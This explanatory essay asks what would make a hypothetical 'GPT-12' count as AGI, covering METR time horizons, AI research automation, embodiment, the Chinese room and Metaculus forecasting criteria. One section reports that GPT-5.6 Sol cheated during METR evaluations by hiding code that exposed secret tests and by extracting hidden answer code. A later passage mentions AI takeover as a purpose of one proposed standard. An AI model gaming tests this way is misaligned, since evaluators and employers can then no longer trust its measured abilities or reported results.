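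The full title of METR's report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks that people have done. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the 228 tasks in use from January. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. By spring, the best models were near the top of the range. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks.

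Models also exploit flaws in the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores such runs:

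| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure may underrate Sol, which could perhaps have solved some of the tasks honestly, but counting it as success would reward a model for finding the answer key. The cheating is itself a problem for an employer, because somebody has to watch a worker who cheats.

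The third difficulty is that software can't grade judgement. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A system that can do a week of programming but can't tell which experiments are useful still needs someone to choose its projects.

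### When would the horizon reach a year?

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Getting from 12 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings. Starting from Astra's 40-hour working week, it takes 5.6. The dates depend on which doubling time we use. In METR's January analysis, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table uses the 196-day and 89-day figures.

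| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours, February 2026 | 7.4 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra: 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | May 2028 | September 2029 |

These dates are for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept for a year's work. If the 80% horizon stays about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, as in the earlier example, it reaches 2,000 hours roughly a year later on the fast trend and almost two years later on the slow one.

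In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by only about four months on the fast trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

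Forecasters who relied on the older trend have been too cautious so far. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would be above 40. Opus 4.6 reached about half the expected figure within weeks, and Astra's horizon of a working week is already at the top of Cotra's range.

The trend could still slow. Part of the recent acceleration probably comes from companies putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, they can't keep multiplying it so quickly. It also works best where a computer can check the result, and a year-long job contains many decisions that nobody can check for months. On the other hand, AI that speeds up AI research could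 shorten the doubling time further.

More fundamentally, the trend may not describe real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured inside Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

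The comparison has weaknesses. Naam derives the METR-style figures from scores on Epoch's capabilities index, so they aren't METR's own measurements. Real work also includes some tasks that nobody could complete, and these can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. But METR makes much the same point about its own tasks, which are clearer than most paid work, come almost entirely from computing, and have lengths based on how long a newcomer would take, though an experienced employee would be faster. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on the benchmark, that would delay the dates by a year and a half on the fast trend, and by longer if Naam is right that they grow more slowly.

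It may be impossible to confirm a one-year horizon the way METR confirmed the short ones. Timing three people on each of twenty year-long tasks would take sixty person-years of skilled work, and the models being tested would be obsolete before anyone finished.

### Automating AI research

Some people prefer a standard that doesn't depend on hours, such as whether AI can fully automate AI research and development. A system would have to choose questions, design and run experiments, notice when a result is wrong, and decide what to build next, with no researcher to correct it.

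METR (2026) judged in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. In the autumn, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

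That judgement dates from September 23, and METR then looked much more closely at Anthropic's internal work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

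Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. This is a long way from full automation. Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of the research in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old speed. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

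$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

AI has to take over only half of the research work to double the pace. If it takes over 90%, the pace is ten times faster, but people still do the remaining tenth, which may be the part that requires the most judgement.

Automated AI research is both too strict and too narrow as a definition of AGI. It is too strict because hardly any human could meet it, not even most people with a doctorate. It is too narrow because a system could meet it and still be hopeless at calming an angry customer. Defenders of the definition can reply that such a system would soon build a successor without that weakness. That may be true, but the AGI would then be the successor rather than the system that met the definition.

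### An AI population that needs no people

Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a still harder standard in a post there that the Effective Altruism Forum republished in early 2026. Cotra thinks arguments about whether AGI has arrived are unproductive, and suggests watching for a completely self-sufficient AI population. This would be a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

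The AIs would have to repair power stations and replace worn-out chips to keep running. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, build data centres and find new materials when the old ones ran short. Cotra thinks a population of AIs that can do all this might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

The standard depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If people still maintained the power grid by hand, AIs capable of maintaining it might not have enough robots to take over the work in time. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because companies that make AI and chips will probably automate their work as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement about the future to discuss. The standard also suits Cotra's purpose of judging when AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone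 before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its power supply.

Self-sufficiency is much less useful for deciding whether GPT-12 is AGI, and Cotra doesn't propose it for that purpose. No human is self-sufficient in this sense. A brilliant engineer alone on an island couldn't make a computer chip, and we wouldn't doubt her intelligence because of that. Self-sufficiency is a property of whole populations and their industries, and GPT-12 would be a single company's product.

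### A brilliant adviser who never acts unasked

All these standards require AGI to work independently. To test that requirement, imagine an adviser who can answer any question about law, medicine, engineering or love better than any expert, but who never does anything unless someone asks. Most people would call her extremely intelligent, and probably generally intelligent too.

But the example leaves out why she doesn't act. If someone asks her to organise a six-month expedition and she does it superbly, she had the ability and lacked only the inclination, or perhaps the permission. If instead she has forgotten by the third week why she ordered the boats, and is still following a plan that the weather has ruined, she lacks something that ordinary adults have, and excellent answers don't make up for it. Planning, remembering and noticing one's own mistakes are mental abilities, and a long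 task tests them together.

Some initiative is part of doing a task well. If a client asks how to reduce a tax bill, and the accounts show that a manager is stealing, a good adviser mentions the theft. A defender of full autonomy could say that even the first adviser lacks initiative, but this example doesn't show that she should be pursuing projects of her own between conversations.

A reasonable definition would therefore require an AGI to be *able* to carry out a long-term goal when someone gives it one, but not to choose its own goals or act without permission. Otherwise, a system could stop counting as AGI just because a company required human approval for its actions.

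### How long the three versions could work alone

The fixed model can plan a six-month expedition in one conversation, but it can't order the boats, and it retains nothing about the expedition the next day. On DeepMind's autonomy scale it is a Consultant, and on OpenAI's scale it reaches only the second stage. It isn't AGI by any definition that requires sustained independent work, though Morris and colleagues wouldn't disqualify it for low autonomy.

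The project agent can run digital projects for weeks, so it counts as AGI if the standard is weeks of computer work and it succeeds about as often as a competent employee. The success rate matters a great deal because if the agent finishes only half of its three-week projects, someone has to check which ones it finished. A standard of months or a year is harder to meet, since the agent must have recorded in its notes every early decision it will need later. It might automate AI research if its judgement about what to try next is good enough, but it couldn't belong to a self-sufficient population without other systems to operate the robots.

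The learning agent has the best chance of working alone for a year. Cotra says today's agents fail at long, open-ended projects because they can't learn on the job and lack flexible long-term memory. The learning agent can learn on the job by definition, and would probably need flexible long-term memory to use that ability well. It could also help run a self-sufficient population, but only if people had first built enough robots, mines and chip factories for it to take over.

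## Whether performance is enough, and whether a boundary exists

The definitions so far judge GPT-12 by what it can do or learn to do. Some people would refuse to call it AGI even if it met all of them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires something more, such as a body, understanding, consciousness or originality.
2. A machine could perform as well as a person without having it.
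3. So performance alone can't show that GPT-12 is AGI.

Other critics reject the question itself. They think human intelligence isn't general either, or that no boundary separates AGI from the systems that come before it.

### A body and a cup of coffee

The coffee test is named after Steve Wozniak, who predicted in an interview that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never" (quoted in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?*, 2007). A participant at an AGI planning meeting, which Goertzel helped to organise, later turned his prediction into a test.

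Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the rules. The robot starts at the front door of a stranger's home and has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the coffee things, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Programming a robot to use every coffee machine in every kitchen would cost more than building a coffee maker into it, so the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. Most ten-year-olds could pass after a week of practice.

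Robots can now do parts of this. *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (University of Edinburgh) describes a robot that makes coffee in a busy kitchen, so Wozniak's prediction was wrong if taken literally. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. Astra chose where to look, built a digital copy of the room, and directed the robot as it gathered coffee bags and threw out spoiled cartons. When someone asked for their medicine, Astra remembered which drawer it was in. Adcock (2026), chief executive of the robot maker Figure, posted four hours of footage of a robot working in 30 rented homes without new training.

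None of these was the full coffee test. The Stanford robot explored the kitchen before it got any chores, and it could walk, pick things up, put them down and open drawers, but it couldn't pour. Demonstrations also tend to look better than ordinary use. In *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, 龚 (2026) describes a robot dog at a trade fair in November that couldn't demonstrate its ability to find lost objects because of the crowd. A researcher told 龚 that the main difficulty is now working safely and reliably in homes that are all different, rather than performing any single action.

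The kitchen experiment also makes it harder to believe that intelligence requires a body. The researchers didn't retrain Astra for the robot. If a body were necessary, Astra would have become more intelligent when they connected it to the robot and less intelligent when they switched the robot off. It seems more natural to say that Astra gained a new way to use the abilities it already had.

Chen and colleagues, as Johnson reports, point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that nobody thought him less intelligent for it. A defender of embodiment can answer that Hawking could walk and handle objects until his twenties. His case shows that a person can keep their intelligence after losing movement, but not that intelligence can develop without movement. A machine that has learned about cups only from text might lack something that a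 toddler learns by dropping them.

That worry is reasonable, but if the machine does lack something, it should give worse answers about cups. The worry is then about performance, and a body is one way to improve it. Anyone who wants to exclude the fixed model and the project agent for having no body needs a definition that includes physical tasks, such as making coffee.

### Understanding

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that performance doesn't prove understanding. An English speaker sits alone in a room with a book of rules, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out answers so good that they think he speaks the language, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues:

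1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running a program isn't enough for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's broader conclusion that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

The usual answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle responded that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

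Searle's Chinese room argument is less decisive than it looks. Suppose we ask the man in English what he likes to eat, and he says roast beef. When we ask in Chinese, the rules might lead him to write that he likes dumplings and can't stand beef. The Chinese answers express preferences he doesn't have or know about, so his lack of understanding may be weak evidence about the process he is carrying out. That process is also hard to imagine. A model that uses a trillion weights needs about two trillion arithmetic operations for each word, and a man doing one per second would take some 63,000 years to produce the first word. Our intuitions about a man with a rule book may not be reliable for a process like this, though Searle's defenders can fairly say that speed has nothing to do with understanding.

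Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that he was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He contrasted it with weak AI, which only simulates thought. GPT-12 could meet every definition in the previous sections and still be weak AI. The argument also applies equally to all three versions and to a pocket calculator, so it can't help decide how capable a system has to be.

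One reply would favour the learning agent. If the room were inside a robot with cameras and hands, the characters would be connected to real cups and dumplings, and that connection might provide the missing understanding. Searle answered that the cameras would only send in more symbols for the man to shuffle.

Another objection about understanding can be tested. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data and, as Johnson describes the objection, infer that the models will fail on truly new problems. Astra's success at unfamiliar games and the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, cautions that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

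### Consciousness

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean something else, such as whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. Researchers mostly leave consciousness out of their definitions on purpose. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) considered adding subjective experience to their map of AGI definitions but left it out, because engineers have no test that could disprove a claim that a machine has it.

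Suppose two copies of GPT-12 always gave the same answers, but only one was conscious. We couldn't find out which by giving them exams, jobs or puzzle games. If AGI required consciousness, we couldn't currently determine whether any of the three versions qualified.

A better reason than convenience for leaving consciousness out of the definition of AGI is that it seems to be separate from general ability. A mouse can probably feel pain, but it can't do the intellectual work that people do. People would need to investigate whether GPT-12 can suffer even if it wasn't AGI, because the answer would matter a great deal for how they should treat it.

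### Originality, and the need for so much data

Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark resembles one from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has long doubted that language models can lead to human-level AI. According to The Decoder, LeCun thinks real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills.

AI had produced new mathematics by 2026, so the complaint that it can't produce anything new was wrong by then. The models can't have copied the Navier–Stokes proof or the proof of the new bound on gaps between primes, because nobody had written them. Goertzel says Astra does nothing he couldn't do alone. That may well be true of what he uses it for, but few people could have improved the bound on prime gaps.

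A narrower objection still applies, because people had posed these problems and a computer could check the answers. Choosing a new question, or inventing a concept that other people find useful, takes a different kind of originality, and the models Epoch tested on research tasks mostly reused existing ideas. But this is too much to require of AGI, since hardly anyone has founded a branch of mathematics. Ordinary originality is more like finding a new way to explain an overdue invoice to an offended supplier. The project agent would need plenty of this kind to do its job well, and we could see from its work whether it had it.

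The mathematical results don't answer Bach's objection, which concerns how much computing power and data intelligence should require. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need vast amounts of computing power for the simplest query, and that it would learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less. No human meets that standard, so it can't be a test of human-level intelligence. A lower standard would require GPT-12 to learn from about as little as a person does. That would matter much more for skills it doesn't have yet, as the bookkeeping firm would find if it changed its accounting software, than for skills it already has, since the firm's accounts are no worse because the model read a billion web pages before it could do them.

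### Is anyone's intelligence general?

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said that we find walking and seeing easy and think of chess as a great intellectual achievement, yet we are terrible at chess compared with computers because we can't hold enough positions in memory.

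Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, which means they come close to the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

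In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied that even if the brain is an approximate Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They write that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

They are right about the sliver. Consider all the rules that give a yes or no answer based on 100 yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a rule can give either answer for each combination. The number of possible rules is therefore

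$$2^{2^{100}} \approx 2^{1.3 \times 10^{30}}$$

A system with a trillion bits of memory can be in at most $2^{10^{12}}$ states, so it can represent only an extremely small share of these rules.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which roughly states that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose, for example, that a system sees the start of a string of ones and zeros and has to predict the next digit. Exactly half of all possible strings that start this way continue with a one, so averaged over all of them, any predictor is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. A predictor can do better only if some strings are more likely than others, and it is then specialised for a world where those strings are more likely.

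But almost all of those rules and strings are patternless, and nobody would ever need to learn them. Failing to predict random digits isn't a gap in anyone's intelligence. So if "general" means able to do everything, nothing is general, and the word is useless. Hassabis's standard is too loose. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop could also run any program, including any learning program, so the standard hardly separates people from laptops. People who ask whether GPT-12 is general want to know how much of what matters to them it can do or learn with the time and memory it actually has, which is a matter of degree.

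Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, and can also do useful things humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The learning agent might qualify if it learned fast enough. But this definition requires deciding which tasks are important, and people already disagree about that when they define AGI.

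### AGI as a milestone and as a goal

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case against a boundary. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and it changed the world at once. They think AGI will have neither property, because no particular level of ability has special significance and new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, as electricity did. They conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI would have no implications for businesses, governments or safety.

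Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions by whether they concern a system's effects, its internal workings or its behaviour, and find a serious fault in each kind. People can confirm the effects only long after a system's release, internal workings are hard to observe, and definitions based on behaviour lead developers to train for the tests. They also imagine an improved version of OpenAI's o3 that can find any web page and run any program. It plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, and it meets some definitions of AGI. Yet they expect it to fail badly at many real tasks and to learn nothing lasting from them, which would make it similar to the project agent without its notes.

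The arguments of September 2026 support their first point, since Brockman would not have had three candidates if AGI were as obvious as an explosion. Their second point is probably right about the economy as a whole, but they make an exception for AI that could speed up its own development without limit. Its effects might come suddenly, and they want early warnings of this. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research makes that exception more important than it seemed in 2025. As they point out, though, a system could be AGI without being close to this kind of acceleration, or be close to it without being AGI. People who are worried about it should therefore watch the pace of AI research, whatever they call AGI.

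Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI makes six traps worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word without noticing that they want different things. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers call a tool general to put off deciding what it is for. The others are poor science, treating value judgements as technical ones, goals adopted because of luck or incentives, and the exclusion of other disciplines and communities. They recommend several specific goals in place of a single vague one.

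They also collect eight meanings of "general" from AI research. These give different results for GPT-12:

| Meaning of "general" | Do the three versions differ? |
|---|---|
| Does a variety of tasks | Yes, each does more than the one before |
| Can learn any task, rather than doing many set ones | Yes, the learning agent has the best claim |
| Copes with tasks that weren't in its training | Perhaps, on tasks that take longer than a conversation |
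| Handles many kinds of data | Yes, the learning agent also uses a robot's sensors |
| Does things that surprise people | That depends on the people |
| Can pursue a variety of goals | Yes, the fixed model can only answer |
| Accepts problems in a general language | No, all three do |
| Represents the world internally in a general way | Nobody can tell from performance alone |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case that researchers should say which of these they mean. It follows that the question about GPT-12 has several answers rather than none.

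### Clear cases without a sharp edge

Suppose engineers list 10,000 tasks and build a series of systems. The first can't do any of them, and each later system can do one more than the one before it. Almost everyone would agree that the first system isn't AGI, and most would agree that the final one is. It seems absurd that a single task could turn a system into AGI. But if one more task never makes the difference, then the final system isn't AGI either.

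This is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, which arises for any vague word, such as "tall" or "bald". The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If he is right, system 8,215 could be AGI even though system 8,214 isn't. Other philosophers say that a vague description is definitely true only if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line. On this view, a calculator definitely isn't AGI and a sufficiently good learning agent definitely is, but the project agent may be neither definitely AGI nor definitely not AGI.

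"AGI" is harder to apply than "tall" because height can be measured on one scale. People who disagree about who is tall can still agree on who is taller. AGI combines breadth, quality, learning, independence and perhaps physical skill, and there is no common scale for weighing them against each other. If GPT-12 writes better contracts than its predecessor but forgets more, people who have seen all the same measurements may still disagree about which model is closer to AGI.

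The lack of a sharp boundary is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who names the day AGI arrived. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the definition based on an educated adult's abilities, also doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven. He worries that AI may already have dangerous abilities while it is weak in other ways. Still, a difference can be real without a sharp boundary, as the difference between day and night is. When people need a precise line, as the law does for adulthood, they choose one and accept that it is partly arbitrary.

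### Banning the word

The American philosopher William James once came across a group of people arguing about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The squirrel clung to a tree trunk and, as the man walked around the tree, kept moving so that the trunk was always between them. James answered that the man did go round the squirrel if "going round" meant being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it meant being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people made that distinction, they had nothing left to argue about.

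In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers retells the story and calls a dispute verbal when it arises only because people disagree about what a word means. He tests for this by banning the word and seeing whether they can still find something to disagree about. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, on his essay website Read the Sequences, recommends doing this with "artificial intelligence", since people who seem to share a belief about it may expect quite different things to happen.

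One person calls the fixed model AGI because it can answer almost any question, while another denies this because it soon forgets everything. They agree on both facts about the model, so their dispute, like the one about the squirrel, is over the word. The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis was also largely about wording. In January 2026, a month after their argument, Fortune (2026) reported that both had said at Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

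The ban doesn't remove every disagreement about GPT-12:

| Remaining question | What might settle it |
|---|---|
| Do the project agent's notes still work after a year? | A trial that lasts a year |
| Are its three-week projects as good as a professional's? | Experts who compare them without knowing which is which |
| Can the learning agent pick up a trade as fast as an apprentice? | The same training for both |
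| Is any version conscious? | No known test |
| Should a firm let it make payments without approval? | Evidence about its errors, and a decision about acceptable risk |

These are better questions than whether GPT-12 is AGI, because people can say what they would accept as an answer to most of them.

*Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a book chapter, objects that Chalmers's method assumes we control what our words mean. Philosophers can agree to use "AGI-1" and "AGI-2" with different meanings, but newspapers will go on printing "AGI". Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. A judge may have to decide what "murder" covers, and a contract dispute can depend on a single word. Words like "torture" also carry a judgement, so applying them changes how people react. "AGI" has a similar effect to some degree, so a company benefits if it persuades the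 public to use the word for GPT-12, even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

### Moving the goalposts

Both sides accuse each other of changing the standard. The charge against the sceptics is that they move the boundary whenever machines reach it. According to Musser, the field did this for decades, after each advance in chess, Go or conversation. Forrester's complaint about Marcus's ten tasks is a recent version of this charge. A sceptic who asks for a revolutionary discovery after a model has passed the exams is asking for more than most people could do.

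But people can have good reason to change a test after a machine passes it, because the result may show that the test didn't measure what they thought it did. People once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play excellent chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but couldn't do anything else, which showed that excellent chess didn't require it. GPT-4.5 later passed for human in five-minute chats, which showed that this test was also easier than general intelligence.

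Some supposedly new demands are also old. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A critic who expects GPT-12 to grease a car is therefore using a standard that an AI optimist set before personal computers existed.

The definition of AGI can also become easier to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in AI Snake Oil that companies have enormous incentives to declare a near-future system AGI, since their valuations may partly depend on having promised it. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI by paid work, but by September 2026 Brockman was calling it a "spiritual concept", which is a much easier standard to meet. Marcus called Huang's announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

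Forrester deserves some credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, and for not changing them afterwards. It had defined AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools. But the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", covers systems that work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with "autonomously" or "across domains". Astra met the low standard Forrester had set for this first stage, though its learning did not carry over between sessions.

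Whether a change of standard is fair depends on which ability the old test was meant to show, and on whether people who pass the test usually have that ability. Suppose the owner of the bookkeeping firm says that any system able to close the quarter's accounts alone is AGI. The project agent closes them perfectly but doesn't notice that a manager has been stealing, so the owner says it isn't AGI. If human bookkeepers who can close the accounts usually notice theft too, she reasonably treated one skill as a sign of the other and has learned that this sign doesn't work for machines. If most of them would also have missed the theft, she is changing the standard unfairly.

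## How forecasts, bets and contracts define AGI

People who publicly forecast AGI, bet on it or sign contracts that depend on it need to set a standard before anyone knows the result, whereas the owner of a bookkeeping firm can change hers whenever she likes. Forecasters call the written conditions resolution criteria. Good criteria let strangers settle a bet without agreeing on what intelligence is, but the outcome can depend on a detail that hardly anyone would call essential, such as a video game from 1984.

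### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts and combines them into a single estimate. Two of its questions about AGI have been open since 2020. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), consists of tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily do. The tasks set by Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, are ones that at least some people can do. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises both sets of conditions:

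| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize type | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Exam | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the pages | Get high marks on a multiple-choice test covering many fields |
| Reasoning or coding | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Score 90% on interview-level coding problems |
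| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a 1:8 scale model car |

To win the Loebner Silver Prize, a program had to convince judges that the human was the machine. The rules copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* require judges in the adversarial test to ask interesting and difficult questions to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The invoice didn't fit in the envelope because it was too small", where the reader has to work out that "it" is the envelope.

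Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the remaining rules for the easier question. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and it must learn the Atari game in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. It must also be "unified", able, for instance, to explain its answer to an exam question or describe the game while playing. Four specialised programs packaged together would therefore not qualify.

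A credible statement by the system's developers or a demonstration can settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author chooses two AI experts and the three of them vote. The official date is then the day the system's abilities first became public, so a vote in 2028 could establish that weakly general AI had arrived in 2026.

Metaculus's general question was still open in early December 2026, with a combined estimate of April 15, 2030 from about 1,900 forecasters. That is eleven days later than the February 2025 estimate of April 4, 2030, despite almost two years of rapid progress. In between, the estimate slipped to October 2033 by October 2025 and then came back.

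In October 2025, forecasters estimated that weakly general AI would arrive in August 2027, but gave a 25% chance that it would arrive after March 2031. That same month, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, more than four years before the estimate for general AI. Only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, and its test may differ from Barnett's. Still, the gap suggests that forecasters expected something other than conversation to delay general AI, most likely the model car requirement.

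### Disputes over the wording

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Mollick counted three of the four conditions for weakly general AI as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the rules require a single system, and he counted three different models. A newer model could presumably do all three, so this is probably a fault in his tally rather than a real obstacle.

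The limit on SAT exams is harder to get around. Developers train models on a large part of the web, which is full of practice papers, so a literal reading would exclude nearly every current language model. The limit exists to stop a model from memorising answers, and a model that helps prove new theorems clearly isn't relying on memorised school exams. But a judge who waived the limit for that reason would no longer be applying the rule that people bet on.

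Traders had similar worries about Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which at one point stood at 29%. One bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another wanted to bet but didn't because the market would rely on agreement among "industry experts", whom this trader considered biased.

Even a question about what companies claim needs careful wording. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major lab would claim during 2025 that it had developed AGI. If the question had covered 2026, they would have had to decide whether Brockman's remarks that September counted, since Fried reports them as his personal belief.

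A more basic objection is that both sets of conditions list separate tasks, and a developer could train for each one without building anything general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance at 76%, though the market was tiny and used play money. Its author worried that a rigid model that couldn't create new abilities for itself could still meet the conditions. A defender could reply that in 2020 it was reasonable to think only a fairly general system would ever do all four tasks, but people once thought the same about chess.

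### GPT-12 under the two sets of rules

If the judges enforce the SAT limit, none of the three versions of GPT-12 counts as weakly general, since all three presumably had the same training. The table assumes the judges waive the limit.

| Version | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Depends on the Atari game | Fails on the model car |
| Project agent | Passes | Fails on the model car |
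| Learning agent | Passes | Depends on the adversarial Turing test |

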